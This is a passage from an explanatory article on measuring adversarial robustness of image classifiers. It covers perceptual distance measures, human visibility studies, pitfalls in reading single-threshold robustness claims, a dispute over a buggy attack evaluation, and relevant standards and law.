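Here μ is the average brightness of a window, σ² is its variance, and σₓᵧ is the covariance, which is high when the two windows get lighter and darker in the same places. The first bracket compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and structure together. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the result stable in dark or flat windows, usually 6.5 and 58.5 on the 0-to-255 scale. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows. Identical images score 1, and lower scores mean less similarity.

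The table shows the formula applied to single windows. The speckle raises half the pixels by 8 levels and lowers the rest by 8, in a pattern unrelated to the picture.

| Change to the window | Maximum pixel difference | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Brightening from an average of 128 to 136 | 8 | 0.998 |
| Speckle on heavy texture (standard deviation 40) | 8 | 0.98 |
| Speckle on a nearly flat wall (standard deviation 2) | 8 | 0.51 |
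| One-pixel shift of one-pixel stripes, alternating between 100 and 150 | 50 | −0.91 |

The middle rows agree with the experiments on masking, in which people missed noise in textured areas and noticed it in smooth ones. The last row shows that SSIM does not solve the problem of shifts. Moving the stripes by one pixel puts every light stripe where a dark one was, so the covariance is as negative as it can be. Zhang and colleagues note that SSIM was not designed for cases where geometric distortion matters much. SSIM also did far worse than maximum pixel difference in Sen and colleagues' experiment with ten directions.

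### Colour distance: comparing how colours look

CIEDE2000 is a standard formula for how different two colours look. It describes each colour by its lightness (L), its chroma or strength (C) and its hue (H), then combines the differences:

ΔE = √[(ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R].

The values of S depend on the colours and come from large studies of human observers. R adjusts for how differences in chroma and hue interact. Three further constants are usually 1. As a rule of thumb, *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) treats a difference below 1 as invisible, 1 to 2 as visible on close inspection, 2 to 10 as visible at a glance, and anything above 10 as a different colour.

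Zhao and colleagues measure the change to a whole image by calculating ΔE for every pixel and taking the L2 norm of these values. They changed Carlini and Wagner's attack to minimise this norm instead of the L2 distance between pixel values. The table compares their attack with two ordinary attacks on 1,000 photographs of 299 × 299 pixels. All three succeeded on every photograph. Dividing the norm by 299, the square root of the number of pixels, gives a typical difference per pixel.

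| Attack | Maximum pixel difference, in levels | Total colour distance | Typical ΔE per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated gradient-sign steps | 1.6 | 318 | 1.06 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 8.5 | 114 | 0.38 |
| Version that minimises colour distance | 15.6 | 68 | 0.23 |

The two measures rank the attacks in opposite order. The gradient-sign attack changes many values slightly, while the other two make larger changes in fewer places or in colours to which people are less sensitive.

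The attack in the last row was designed to minimise the total, so its low total is not independent evidence that people notice less. The typical difference is well below 1 for the last two attacks, so the improvement may be hard to see. Zhao and colleagues accept that the benefit can be slight when perturbations are small. They found that it matters more for attacks that make the network very confident in its wrong answer, which need larger changes.

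CIEDE2000 compares each pixel only with the pixel in the same position, so a one-pixel shift still produces a large distance at every edge. It also ignores texture, so noise on a smooth surface gets the same result as noise in grass of the same colour. Attacks that use CIEDE2000 take more computation, so *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) uses the simpler straight-line distance in CIELAB, an older colour space designed to match perceived differences.

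### LPIPS: comparing a network's responses

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares what a trained neural network, usually an image classifier, computes internally for each image. Each layer of the network produces a grid with a list of numbers at each position, one for each pattern the layer responds to. Zhang and colleagues calculate the distance in four steps.

1. Run both images through the network and record the responses of several layers.
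2. At each position, scale the list of responses to a length of 1.
3. Subtract one list from the other, multiply each difference by a weight, square the results and add them.
4. Average over the positions in each layer, then add up the layers.

Suppose the two responses at a position are 3 and 4 for the original image and 4 and 3 for the altered image. Scaling each pair to unit length gives 0.6 and 0.8 for the original and 0.8 and 0.6 for the altered image. With both weights at 1, the squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the altered image had produced 6 and 8, the distance would be 0, because scaling removes a change that multiplies all the responses by the same factor.

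Zhang and colleagues learned the weights from about 484,000 human judgements. In most trials, people saw a 64 × 64 pixel patch with two distorted copies and chose the copy closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, shifts, compression and the output of image-processing programs. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) still uses these judgements to compare networks with people.

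Before any adjustment to these human judgements, three classification networks averaged between 67.0% and 68.9% across six test sets, compared with 63.2% for L2 and 63.1% for SSIM. A typical person would score only 73.9%, because people disagree about many of the patches, so the best network closed about half of the gap between L2 and a person. Learning the weights raised the scores on real image-processing output by another 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points. Retraining the whole network on the human judgements made it worse on that output, though better on the kinds of distortion it had trained on.

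Choosing the closer of two visibly distorted patches is a different task from noticing a faint change. Zhang and colleagues also asked people whether two patches were the same, and measures that did well on one task generally did well on the other. LPIPS does not always lead on this second task. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) reports that a method with no training data scored 55.9% in one category of distortion, compared with 46.9% for LPIPS, though LPIPS did better elsewhere.

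### Named changes with their own limits

A tester can also list the changes that a classifier must tolerate, each with a limit in its own units, instead of using a single distance. The list might include rotation by up to 5 degrees, a shift of up to 3 pixels, blur up to a certain width and JPEG compression down to a certain quality. A one-pixel shift is then measured as one pixel, however much it changes the pixel values.

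These limits are easier to explain to an engineer, and some of the sets are small enough to search almost completely. Testing rotations from −5 to 5 degrees in half-degree steps, combined with every whole-pixel shift of up to 3 in each direction, requires 21 × 7 × 7 = 1,029 versions of each image. The weakness is that the test covers only the changes someone chose to include.

Each limit still needs a reason, and if the change has to be invisible, the limit can be set directly from what people can see. Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024), in *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, did this for shifts, rotations, and changes in scale and the colour of the light, then checked whether existing measures could have predicted people's thresholds.

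Their method first puts the measures on a common scale from 0 to 1, using a database of distorted pictures that people have rated. In 1,500 trials, five observers tried to pick the distorted picture from a pair, and they were right 75% of the time when the distance on this scale was 0.44. For each measure, the researchers found how large a rotation, shift or other change produced a distance of 0.44, and compared it with the smallest change people could detect. They tested four measures based on deep networks, SSIM and pixel distance, and none matched people on all four kinds of change. Five observers are too few to establish a threshold for the public, but the result is a good reason to measure the limit for a rotation instead of calculating it from an LPIPS score.

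### Replacing the pixel bound with LPIPS

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) proposed a threat model that allows every change people cannot see, whether it alters pixel values, colours or the positions of edges. Nobody can calculate that set of changes, so the paper instead allowed any image within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original.

Their version of LPIPS omits the learned weights and takes a square root at the end, so its bound of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 equals 0.25 in Zhang and colleagues' formula with all weights set to 1. Comparing LPIPS numbers from two papers therefore requires checking which version each used.

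To test the substitute measure, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked whether the two were the same. Some pairs were identical, and the rest contained an original and an altered copy. Each photograph appeared for one second, with a quarter-second blank screen between them. The researchers used seven attacks at three strengths each and collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Participants wrongly said "different" for only 4.1% of identical pairs.

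For each attack, the researchers compared the average LPIPS distance with the share of pairs that people called different. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet, an early image classifier. It was lower with other networks, but even a network with random weights gave a higher correlation than L2.

The 0.94 correlation is between averages over many pictures. Suppose people notice an attack in 30% of pairs because the noise is obvious in those photographs and invisible in the rest. The correlation cannot show whether LPIPS gives the photographs with obvious noise higher scores. It supports using LPIPS to compare attacks or to set them to roughly equal strengths, but it gives much weaker support for using one LPIPS limit to decide whether a particular image looks unchanged.

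Laidlaw and colleagues also trained classifiers against changes within the LPIPS bound, a method they call perceptual adversarial training. The table gives accuracy on 100 classes from ImageNet. The spatial attack moves pixels slightly, the recolouring attack remaps colours across the image, and the JPEG attack alters the numbers that JPEG compression stores. An image counts as correct in the last column only if the model classifies it correctly under all five attacks.

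| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | Spatial | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| LPIPS | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

The LPIPS model was not trained on any of these five attacks, so its robustness carried over to other kinds of change. Its overall improvement over L2 training came from the spatial and recolouring attacks, and it was slightly worse on the other three.

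The LPIPS-trained model also did worse than the L-infinity model on unaltered photographs and on attacks within the L-infinity bound. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 49.0% after L-infinity training and 30.2% after LPIPS training. If an attacker can make only small pixel changes, LPIPS training would reduce protection without any benefit in return.

Robustness within the LPIPS bound itself remained very poor. The strongest attack, which maximised the classifier's error and penalised images that went beyond the bound, reduced the accuracy of the ImageNet model in the last row to 2.4%. Testing the same model against a narrower set of changes would have made it look far safer.

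### Can an attacker fool the measure?

LPIPS relies on the same kind of network that adversarial examples fool. An attacker who searches within an LPIPS bound could find a change that is obvious to people but barely affects the network's responses. An invisible change can also disturb the responses a lot. Sen and colleagues' very high ratios for distances inside a network suggest that such mismatches are common.

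Two of the seven attacks in Laidlaw and colleagues' human study searched within an LPIPS bound, so the study partly tests whether attacks can exploit blind spots in LPIPS. The high correlation suggests that those two attacks did not find large blind spots at the strengths tested. Large blind spots might still appear with a different attack, a larger bound or a different network.

Results also depend on which network supplies the responses. Laidlaw and colleagues sometimes calculated the distance with the classifier they were training, as with the model in the last row of the table. The classifier changes during training, so the same bound permits different images at the end than at the start. They avoided this in the final tests by calculating the distance with a separate AlexNet. Anyone reporting an LPIPS figure needs to name the network, its training data and the version of the formula.

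Fazlija and colleagues found what looks like a more serious failure. They compared six attacks using scores based on the responses of DINOv2, a large image network from Meta. Unlike LPIPS, these scores compare a whole set of altered pictures with a set of real ones, but they also rely on the assumption that similar responses mean similar appearance. The researchers combined seven such scores into one, where higher is better. The table compares the combined score with how much less real the altered pictures looked to people than the unaltered ones, on a scale from −2 to +2.

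| Attack | Loss of realism, according to people | Combined score from network responses | Approximate number of altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 2.72 | 29 | 2,700 |
| cAdv | 2.59 | 18 | 910 |
| DiffAttack | 2.39 | 17 | 1,340 |
| SemanticAdv | 1.98 | 16 | 420 |
| ACA | 1.87 | 11 | 1,270 |
| AdvPP | 1.11 | 14 | 240 |

The scores almost completely reverse people's ranking of how real the images looked. NCF, which often covers the picture in unrealistic colours, looked least real to people but got the best score.

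The reversal may be partly due to set size, because the sets contain only images from successful attacks, and NCF succeeded more than ten times as often as AdvPP. One of the seven scores, the Fréchet distance, tends to be worse for small sets, and two others reward a set for covering more of the real images. A fair comparison would use sets of equal size. Even then, the images would still need to be inspected if a score ranked NCF first.

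### What recent papers report

Many researchers now keep the pixel bound and publish perceptual scores alongside it. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* does this for an attack on models that answer questions about pictures. The attack changes how confident the model appears without changing its answer. The table gives the attack's average perceptual scores next to those for two harmless operations.

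| Change | LPIPS (lower is closer) | SSIM (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack at 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Cropping by two pixels and resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |
| Light JPEG compression | 0.006 | 0.967 |

Including harmless operations is good practice, because few readers know whether 0.067 is a lot. But comparison with the crop can make the attack seem less noticeable than it is. The crop moves edges slightly, which people rarely notice but both measures penalise, whereas the attack adds noise that can stand out on a smooth surface. Two changes with the same LPIPS score may therefore differ in visibility. Light JPEG compression is a stricter reference, and the attack's LPIPS score is about 11 times that of the compression.

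Scores for individual pictures also varied widely around these averages. The most strongly affected picture had an LPIPS score of 0.385, more than five times the average for the crop.

*RAID*, a collection of altered images used to test detectors of AI-generated images, does not call its changes imperceptible and reports average scores at three bounds.

| Bound | Average LPIPS | Average SSIM |
|---|---|---|
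| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

At 8/255, the standard deviation of LPIPS is 0.07, almost as large as the average, so scores vary widely between pictures under the same bound. The paper describes the two larger bounds as worst cases with clear structural changes.

*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) shows that a tester can also learn more by combining two pixel limits. An L1 limit restricts the total change but allows an attacker to put most of it into a few conspicuous pixels, so the paper adds a cap on the change to any single value. On ImageNet photographs with an L1 limit of 20, one attack on an ordinary network succeeded 89% of the time without a cap and 85% with a cap of 4/255. Most of its success therefore did not depend on conspicuous pixels.

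For selected caps on ImageNet, the changes also scored lower on LPIPS and DISTS. *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions to Two-Alternative Forced Choice* (2024) describes DISTS as an extension of LPIPS that also compares texture. Shirian and colleagues use both scores only as supporting evidence. No single cap suited every attack and model.

### Human tests for changes with no pixel bound

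Attacks that recolour or redraw a picture have no limit on pixel difference, and there is only weak evidence that computed scores can be trusted for them. Fazlija and colleagues designed the SCOOTER protocol for these attacks. It applies the screening, ratings and equivalence test described earlier to pictures from one attack at a time, and includes software for running the study online.

The software draws each person's pictures at random from a large pool, so few people see both versions of the same scene. The statistical model allows for some participants being harsher than others and some pictures looking stranger. A study takes each person about 18 minutes and costs roughly £215, including payments to people who fail the screening.

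Even AdvPP, the best of the six attacks, left a gap of 1.11 points between the ratings of real and altered pictures, far above the test's limit of 0.2. AdvPP also made people less sure about the real pictures, whose average rating was 0.59, compared with about 0.9 to 1.0 in most of the other experiments. An assessor who looked only at the ratings of altered pictures would miss this effect.

The choice of target probably made the attacks more visible. Fazlija and colleagues attacked a network trained to resist L2 or L-infinity perturbations, so that small pixel changes would not be enough to fool it. Against an ordinary network, the same attacks might have succeeded with subtler changes. The result applies to this combination of attack and target, so an assessor should test with the model the application will use.

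The researchers also tried GPT-4o as a cheaper judge, for about $5 for nearly 3,000 pictures. It flagged 89% to 95% of the pictures from four of the attacks, but only 61% from ACA and 29% from AdvPP. Using it to reject obviously visible attacks before a human study could save money. But it cannot show that an attack is invisible, because on average it rated AdvPP's pictures as real when people did not.

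SCOOTER measures whether a picture looks modified, not whether its label is still correct. ACA, for example, produces new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals, so one of them could look real but show a different animal.

### Comparing the measures

The right measure depends on the kind of change and on what the change must preserve. None of the computed measures can guarantee that the correct label is unchanged, because a distance that could would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

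| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum pixel difference | The largest change to any value | Colour sensitivity, texture and the harmlessness of small shifts | Almost none |
| SSIM | Local brightness, contrast and structure, including some masking | The harmlessness of small shifts; differences in sensitivity to colours | Low |
| CIEDE2000 | How different two colours look | Texture and the harmlessness of small shifts | Low for measuring, higher for attacks |
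| LPIPS | Blur and many mixed distortions, especially on average | Blind spots of its network; visibility in a particular picture | A run through a network for each image, and slower attacks |
| Named changes | Known changes, in units that people can check | Anything not on the list | A separate search and limit for each change |
| SCOOTER | Whether pictures look modified without their originals | The correct label; differences visible only beside the original | About £215 and 50 usable participants per attack |

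An assessor with thousands of altered images can use a computed measure to choose which ones people look at first. That sample should include the images with the worst scores and a random selection of the rest. If people notice the change in many of the randomly selected images, the measure is unsuitable for that attack, even if the average score is good.

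## Judging a safety claim that rests on one threshold

A research paper or a supplier might describe an image classifier as "70% robust at 8/255". This usually means that the model still gave the recorded label for 70% of the test images after an attack that could change each colour value by up to 8 levels. The same phrase can also describe much weaker results, so a reader needs more details before relying on the claim.

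### Reading "70% robust at 8/255"

The score applies only to images like those in the test, so a score on CIFAR-10 photographs is poor evidence about X-rays or road signs. Attacks are also slow to run, so testers often use a small sample, which makes the score less precise. With 1,000 randomly chosen images, the sampling error on a score of 70% is about 3 percentage points in either direction, and with 100 images it is about 9.

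Some researchers leave out images that the model misclassified before the attack. If a model gets 85% of unaltered images right and keeps its answer on 70% of those under attack, it is right on only 59.5% of all the attacked images.

The change a limit allows in an image depends on where in the software the tester applied the limit. Many programs normalise each colour value before passing it to the network, by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, a tester who mistakenly applies a limit of 8/255 to the normalised values allows a change of only 2 levels in the image file instead of 8. The model then faces a more lenient test than the stated limit suggests.

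The claim also doesn't name a distance, though writing the bound as a fraction of 255 suggests maximum pixel difference (L-infinity). A good score on that measure may not carry over to others. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested 30 robust models with several distances. One CIFAR-10 model trained against L-infinity changes scored 66.5% at 8/255 but only 7.8% at an L1 bound of 12, also a customary value. That L1 bound lets an attacker move 12 of the image's 3,072 colour values across the full range. The 66.5% therefore doesn't measure how well the model resists an attacker who can add a few bright specks.

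### Failed attacks and proofs

Most robustness scores count failed attacks, so a weak attack can make a fragile model look robust. A common cause of weak attacks is gradient masking, where a defence makes the model's gradients useless for finding damaging changes even though those changes still exist.

One quick check is to raise the bound to 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the picture with any other, so accuracy should fall to zero. When Mahmood and colleagues did this with a ballot classifier, its accuracy was still 16% under one standard attack. The attack had got stuck, so its results at smaller bounds were unreliable too.

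A new defence needs an attack designed for it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 published defences whose inventors had already tried tailored attacks. For more familiar kinds of model, standard attacks are now fairly reliable at the usual L-infinity bounds. Scionis and colleagues chose a larger combination of attacks and compared it with AutoAttack on 13 models they had not used in making that choice. The average L-infinity scores differed by 0.2 percentage points. With L2, their attacks lowered scores by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did, and one ImageNet model's score fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. All their attacks followed gradients, so their agreement with AutoAttack is weaker evidence that a score is reliable when the model's gradients are masked.

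A certificate avoids the problem of weak attacks, but some images may get neither a certificate nor a successful attack. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain that verification programs can give exact answers for many networks but often save time by calculating approximate ranges for the outputs, as in the digit study. If a range is too wide, the program can't determine whether the network is safe.

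For example, suppose a verifier proves that the model's correct answer cannot change for 550 of 1,000 images, and an attack produces errors on another 250. The remaining 200 are undecided, so robust accuracy is between 55% and 75%. A report that gives only one end of this range leaves out useful information. The proof also doesn't show that the recorded label is still correct for the perturbed image, which is why the digit classifier with certificates at 0.4 could be wrong so often.

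### False reassurance and false alarm

A small change to raw data can leave the property someone cares about unchanged or alter it completely. *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about computer programs in general. In one of its examples, an attacker adds a few characters to a database query and gets an entire table of users instead of one record. The paper proposes measuring how much two inputs differ in their relevant properties instead of in their raw data.

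Robustness tests of images usually measure perturbation size in the raw data, so a single threshold can make a system seem safer or less safe than it is. The table gives four examples for a test at 8/255.

| Change | What the test records | Effect on the reader |
|---|---|---|
| A sticker on a road sign fools the model | Nothing, because the change is outside the bound | False reassurance |
| Noise fools the model in a digital file but disappears in printing | A failure | False alarm, if the attacker can only print |
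| Noise turns a horse into a dog, and the model answers "dog" | A failure | False alarm |
| Noise turns a horse into a dog, and the model still answers "horse" | A success | False reassurance |

All four could affect the same model. Its 70% may include wrong answers, and the other 30% may include correct ones, as the 727 invalid CIFAR-10 images showed. As with the digits, changing the bound can't fix both problems.

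### Two models that swap places

The following example is invented. Two classifiers each label the same 1,000 images, and the table shows how many they get right.

| Largest change allowed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 820 |
| 4/255 | 760 | 700 |
| 8/255 | 450 | 560 |

Model A is more accurate at 4/255 and model B is more accurate at 8/255. If each model's accuracy falls in a straight line between the two bounds, the models are equally accurate at about 5.4/255.

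Suppose a tester shows viewers the attacked images and finds that people would report any change above 4/255. Model A is then the better choice whether or not anyone attacks. A buyer who relied on a ranking at 8/255 would choose model B and get 60 more errors per 1,000 attacked images and 80 more per 1,000 ordinary ones.

If viewers would not notice changes up to 8/255, the choice depends on how often attacks occur. Model B avoids 110 errors per 1,000 attacked images but makes 80 more errors per 1,000 ordinary images. With the same kind of weighting as in Goodfellow's comparison, Model B makes fewer errors overall only if attackers alter more than about 42% of the images. Few applications face attacks that often, although a single successful attack may do far more harm than an ordinary error.

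Plotting accuracy at every bound makes such swaps visible. Göpfert (2019) proposed this in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* as an alternative to testing at one threshold. To draw the curve, a tester searches for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify each image. Suppose these changes are 2, 5, 9 and 14 levels for four images, and the model gets a fifth wrong without any change. Three of the five images need a change of more than 4 levels, so robust accuracy is 60% at 4/255. Two need more than 8, so it is 40% at 8/255.

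The ranking of real models can change with the threshold. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* compares small CIFAR-10 networks with different kinds of robust training. The network with ordinary adversarial training scored 62% at 1/255, 32% at 4/255 and 8% at 8/255. Another, trained with a method designed for certificates, scored 57%, 43% and 27%. The first was the best of the four robust networks at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. The paper also proves that, for any two separate sets of thresholds, there exist data and two classifiers such that one classifier wins at every threshold in the first set and the other wins at every threshold in the second.

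Those networks are old and weak by current standards, but Scionis and colleagues found considerable reordering among newer ones. Across the bounds they tested, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places in the ranking under L-infinity, and 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five under L2. However, they saw only one pair of models swap places above the customary L-infinity bound, so most of the L-infinity reordering probably happens at smaller bounds, where differences in ordinary accuracy matter more. A buyer whose application justifies a small bound should be especially careful with a ranking made at a larger one.

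Scionis and colleagues suggest ranking models by the area under the curve, which removes the need to pick a bound. The area still depends on a choice, because it gives equal weight to every bound up to the point where even the best model in the comparison fails on each image. A model can therefore score higher by keeping the same prediction after changes so large that they alter the correct label. Scionis and colleagues also advise users to consider where on the curve robustness matters for their application. The full curve, with the justified bound marked on it, is more useful than either the area or the result at a single bound.

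A curve can also show that someone has tuned a model to the test. In the 2020 comparison, the curves for two models changed slope near the bound used in training. Training may have pushed the smallest damaging changes just beyond that bound without making either model much more robust in general. Testing slightly above the training bound is a simple way to check.

### Worst-case and average-case results

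A high robustness figure can also come from testing with random noise instead of an attack. Such tests measure probabilistic robustness, the probability that the model stays correct when the noise is drawn from a chosen distribution. If one in every thousand random changes to an image fools the model, its probabilistic robustness on that image is 99.9%, but its worst-case score is zero because a change that fools it exists.

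Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, measured both for the same CIFAR-10 network. They also searched for the noise distribution that did the most damage. In the version shown here, that distribution could differ between classes, such as cats and trucks. The percentages are shares of the images that the network classified correctly without noise.

| Type of change | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
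|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step attack | 34.91% | 6.33% | 0.05% |
| Most damaging noise distribution found for each class | 95.57% | 86.51% | 64.88% |
| Uniform random noise | 99.71% | 99.30% | 97.26% |

At 8/255, this network is 6% robust to the attack and 99% robust to uniform noise, and either figure could accurately be reported as its robustness. The difference is large because random changes mostly cancel, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model. The attack result is relevant if somebody can alter the file, and the noise result is relevant if the camera produces uniform noise.

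The middle row is for an assessor who expects random noise but doesn't know its distribution. Wang and colleagues prove that the true minimum score over the allowed distributions lies between the worst-case score and the score for any one of those distributions. If any distribution is allowed, this minimum equals the worst-case score, because one of the distributions always produces the most damaging change.

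The program only estimates the minimum accuracy, and at 16/255 at least one estimate was clearly too high. Accuracy was estimated at 84.17% under noise that could vary with the image, but at 73.25% under noise with the same distribution for every image. The first kind of noise includes the second as a special case, so its true minimum can't be above 73.25%. The estimates are still more conservative than the result for uniform noise, but an assessor should not treat them as guarantees.

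In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare many training methods under both attacks and random noise. They calculate the attack score from all test images but the noise score only from images the model classified correctly without noise. They argue that a model which keeps a wrong answer under noise is not robust in any useful sense. This is reasonable, but it gives the two scores different denominators, and a model with low ordinary accuracy can look more robust to noise than it is.

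The next table shows their noise results for one CIFAR-10 architecture as shares of all test images. Each share is the original score multiplied by the model's accuracy without noise. The bounds of 0.03, 0.08 and 0.12 equal about 8, 20 and 31 levels.

| Training | No noise | AutoAttack | Random noise, 0.03 | Random noise, 0.08 | Random noise, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
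| With uniform random noise | 94.2% | 0% | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 46.3% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |

The adversarially trained network does best at all three noise levels on the paper's measure, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally improves resistance to random noise "for free". But when all images are counted, that network is the worst of the three at a noise level of 0.03, because it misclassifies more images even without noise. It becomes the best only when the noise is much stronger. An operator who faces weak sensor noise and no attackers would do better with one of the other two networks, although both fail completely under attack.

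The average also depends on the type of noise. At a level of 0.1, the ordinary network kept 61.7% of its correct answers under uniform noise, 44.2% under Gaussian noise and 43.2% under Laplace noise. An average-case claim therefore needs evidence about the noise that occurs in the application. Independent noise in each pixel does not represent fog or blur well.

### The dispute over a multi-resolution defence

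Even a clearly stated bound is worthless if the attack exceeds it. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, August 2024) proposed a defence that makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from different layers of a network. Attacks on the model tended to produce noise that looked like the target class, which made the defence more convincing.

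In November 2024, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr argued in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the defence mostly obstructed the attacks used to test it. They reported that their own attack reduced its robust accuracy to nearly zero at 8/255.

Because of a mistake in its code, the attack limited the change in each round to 8 levels from the previous round's result instead of from the original image. A value of 100 could therefore become 108 in the first round, 116 in the second and 124 in the third. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, measured maximum changes of about 15.8 levels after two rounds and 30.5 after four. With the default of 20 rounds, the change could reach 160 levels out of a possible 255. One of the published attack's images had changed by 83 levels, and the noise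 was obvious.

Fort found the problem by rewriting the attack and tracking how much it changed the images, then reading the evaluators' code. Jie Zhang agreed with him by email on 10 December 2024, and Tramèr publicly acknowledged the mistake two days later. The evaluators corrected the code and published new results in February 2025, based on 100 images each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection of small photographs with 100 classes.

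| Dataset | Robust accuracy claimed for the defence at 8/255 | After the corrected attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.8% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.9% | 13.6% |

The correction matters because an undefended network would normally score about zero. But the evaluators' main conclusion, that the defence was far weaker than its inventors had reported, still holds. On CIFAR-10, it also scored well below the 46.3% achieved by the adversarially trained network in Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

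Fort reported a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 with the bound properly enforced. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the evaluators' 13.6%, because he used a larger version of the defence than the one they attacked, which was based on a public demonstration. The evaluators also tested only 100 images, so the 95% confidence interval for their result is roughly 8% to 22%. If both results were for the same model and images, the lower one would be the better estimate, since a successful attack within the bound proves that the model can fail.

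Fort also questioned whether every successful attack within the bound was a failure of the model. At a lecture in Lausanne in November 2024, he showed the audience two pictures with changes of up to 8/255. The changes had switched the model's answer from "house" to "road" on one and from "sea" to "mountain" on the other. The audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mostly agreed with the model's new answers.

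This was an informal demonstration. Fort picked the two pictures, and he gives no head count or results for the unaltered versions. The short list of classes may also have inflated the agreement, as in the experiment with artificial patterns. The CIFAR-10 study of attacked images is much better evidence that changes of 8/255 can alter a correct label, and it suggests they do so in a minority of cases. The lecture therefore doesn't justify dismissing the large drop in the defence's score.

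A short program could easily have caught the coding mistake by loading each original and attacked image, subtracting one from the other and reporting the largest difference. The program should not share any code with the attack, or it may repeat the same error.

### The case for a shared bound

The dispute is also a reason to have a customary bound. Both sides accepted a limit of 8/255, so Fort could show that the attack had exceeded it, and the evaluators could correct their result without arguing about what counted as a small change. If each side had used its own perceptual measure, the dispute would have taken much longer to settle.

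A shared bound also stops researchers from choosing the threshold at which their own method looks best. The theorem about crossing curves shows how much freedom that choice could give them. Without common rules, other differences in evaluation can also be mistaken for progress. Zhang and colleagues list incompatible evaluation methods among the main problems in research on random noise. They found that the code for one earlier method appeared to count images that the model had misclassified before any noise was added, and they excluded those images when they repeated the test.

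A precise mathematical target also helps people who develop training methods and certificates. Nobody can write a comparable formula for "every picture that a voter would accept as an empty bubble". Work on the simpler problem can still produce methods that carry over to harder ones, and it lets researchers reject bad ideas with little effort.

There is also a good argument for treating a small bound as a minimum requirement. A secure classifier has to resist any change that is invisible, leaves the correct label unchanged and is within an attacker's reach, whatever larger changes it must also handle. Passing a test at 1/255 doesn't make a model safe, but a model that fails it will also fail under any wider L-infinity limit, because the wider limit includes the same changes.

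The argument is weaker at 8/255, where some photographs in the CIFAR-10 study no longer matched their labels. A shared bound used as a minimum should therefore be small enough that images rarely stop matching their labels, or the test should exclude the images that do.

*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* criticises single thresholds but accepts that users still need a way to judge which changes are small. Researchers can keep 8/255 as a common reference point, as long as whoever deploys a model also tests it at a bound that suits their application.

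### What standards and law ask

The main US technical guide on attacks against AI systems, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), doesn't recommend how much risk organisations should accept, because that is "highly contextual and specific to applications and use cases". The guide, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 100-2, classifies attacks and defines the terms used to describe them. It is voluntary and creates no legal standard. In a presentation, Vassilev said that organisations can't maximise accuracy and robustness to attacks at the same time, and have to set priorities for each system and use.

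The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 surveys ways to assess robustness, and Part 2 explains how to use formal methods, the techniques that produce certificates. Both parts help a tester organise an assessment, but the tester still has to decide which range of inputs it should cover.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It calls for measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't specify a distance or a bound, so a provider can't demonstrate compliance just by quoting a score at 8/255.

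The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices lists altered inputs that deceive a model among the cybersecurity threats manufacturers should consider, but it sets no general limit on the size of the alteration in pixel values. A universal limit would make little sense for CT scans, because the change in measured X-ray attenuation that 8/255 represents depends on the window, which is the range of CT values mapped to the image's gray scale.

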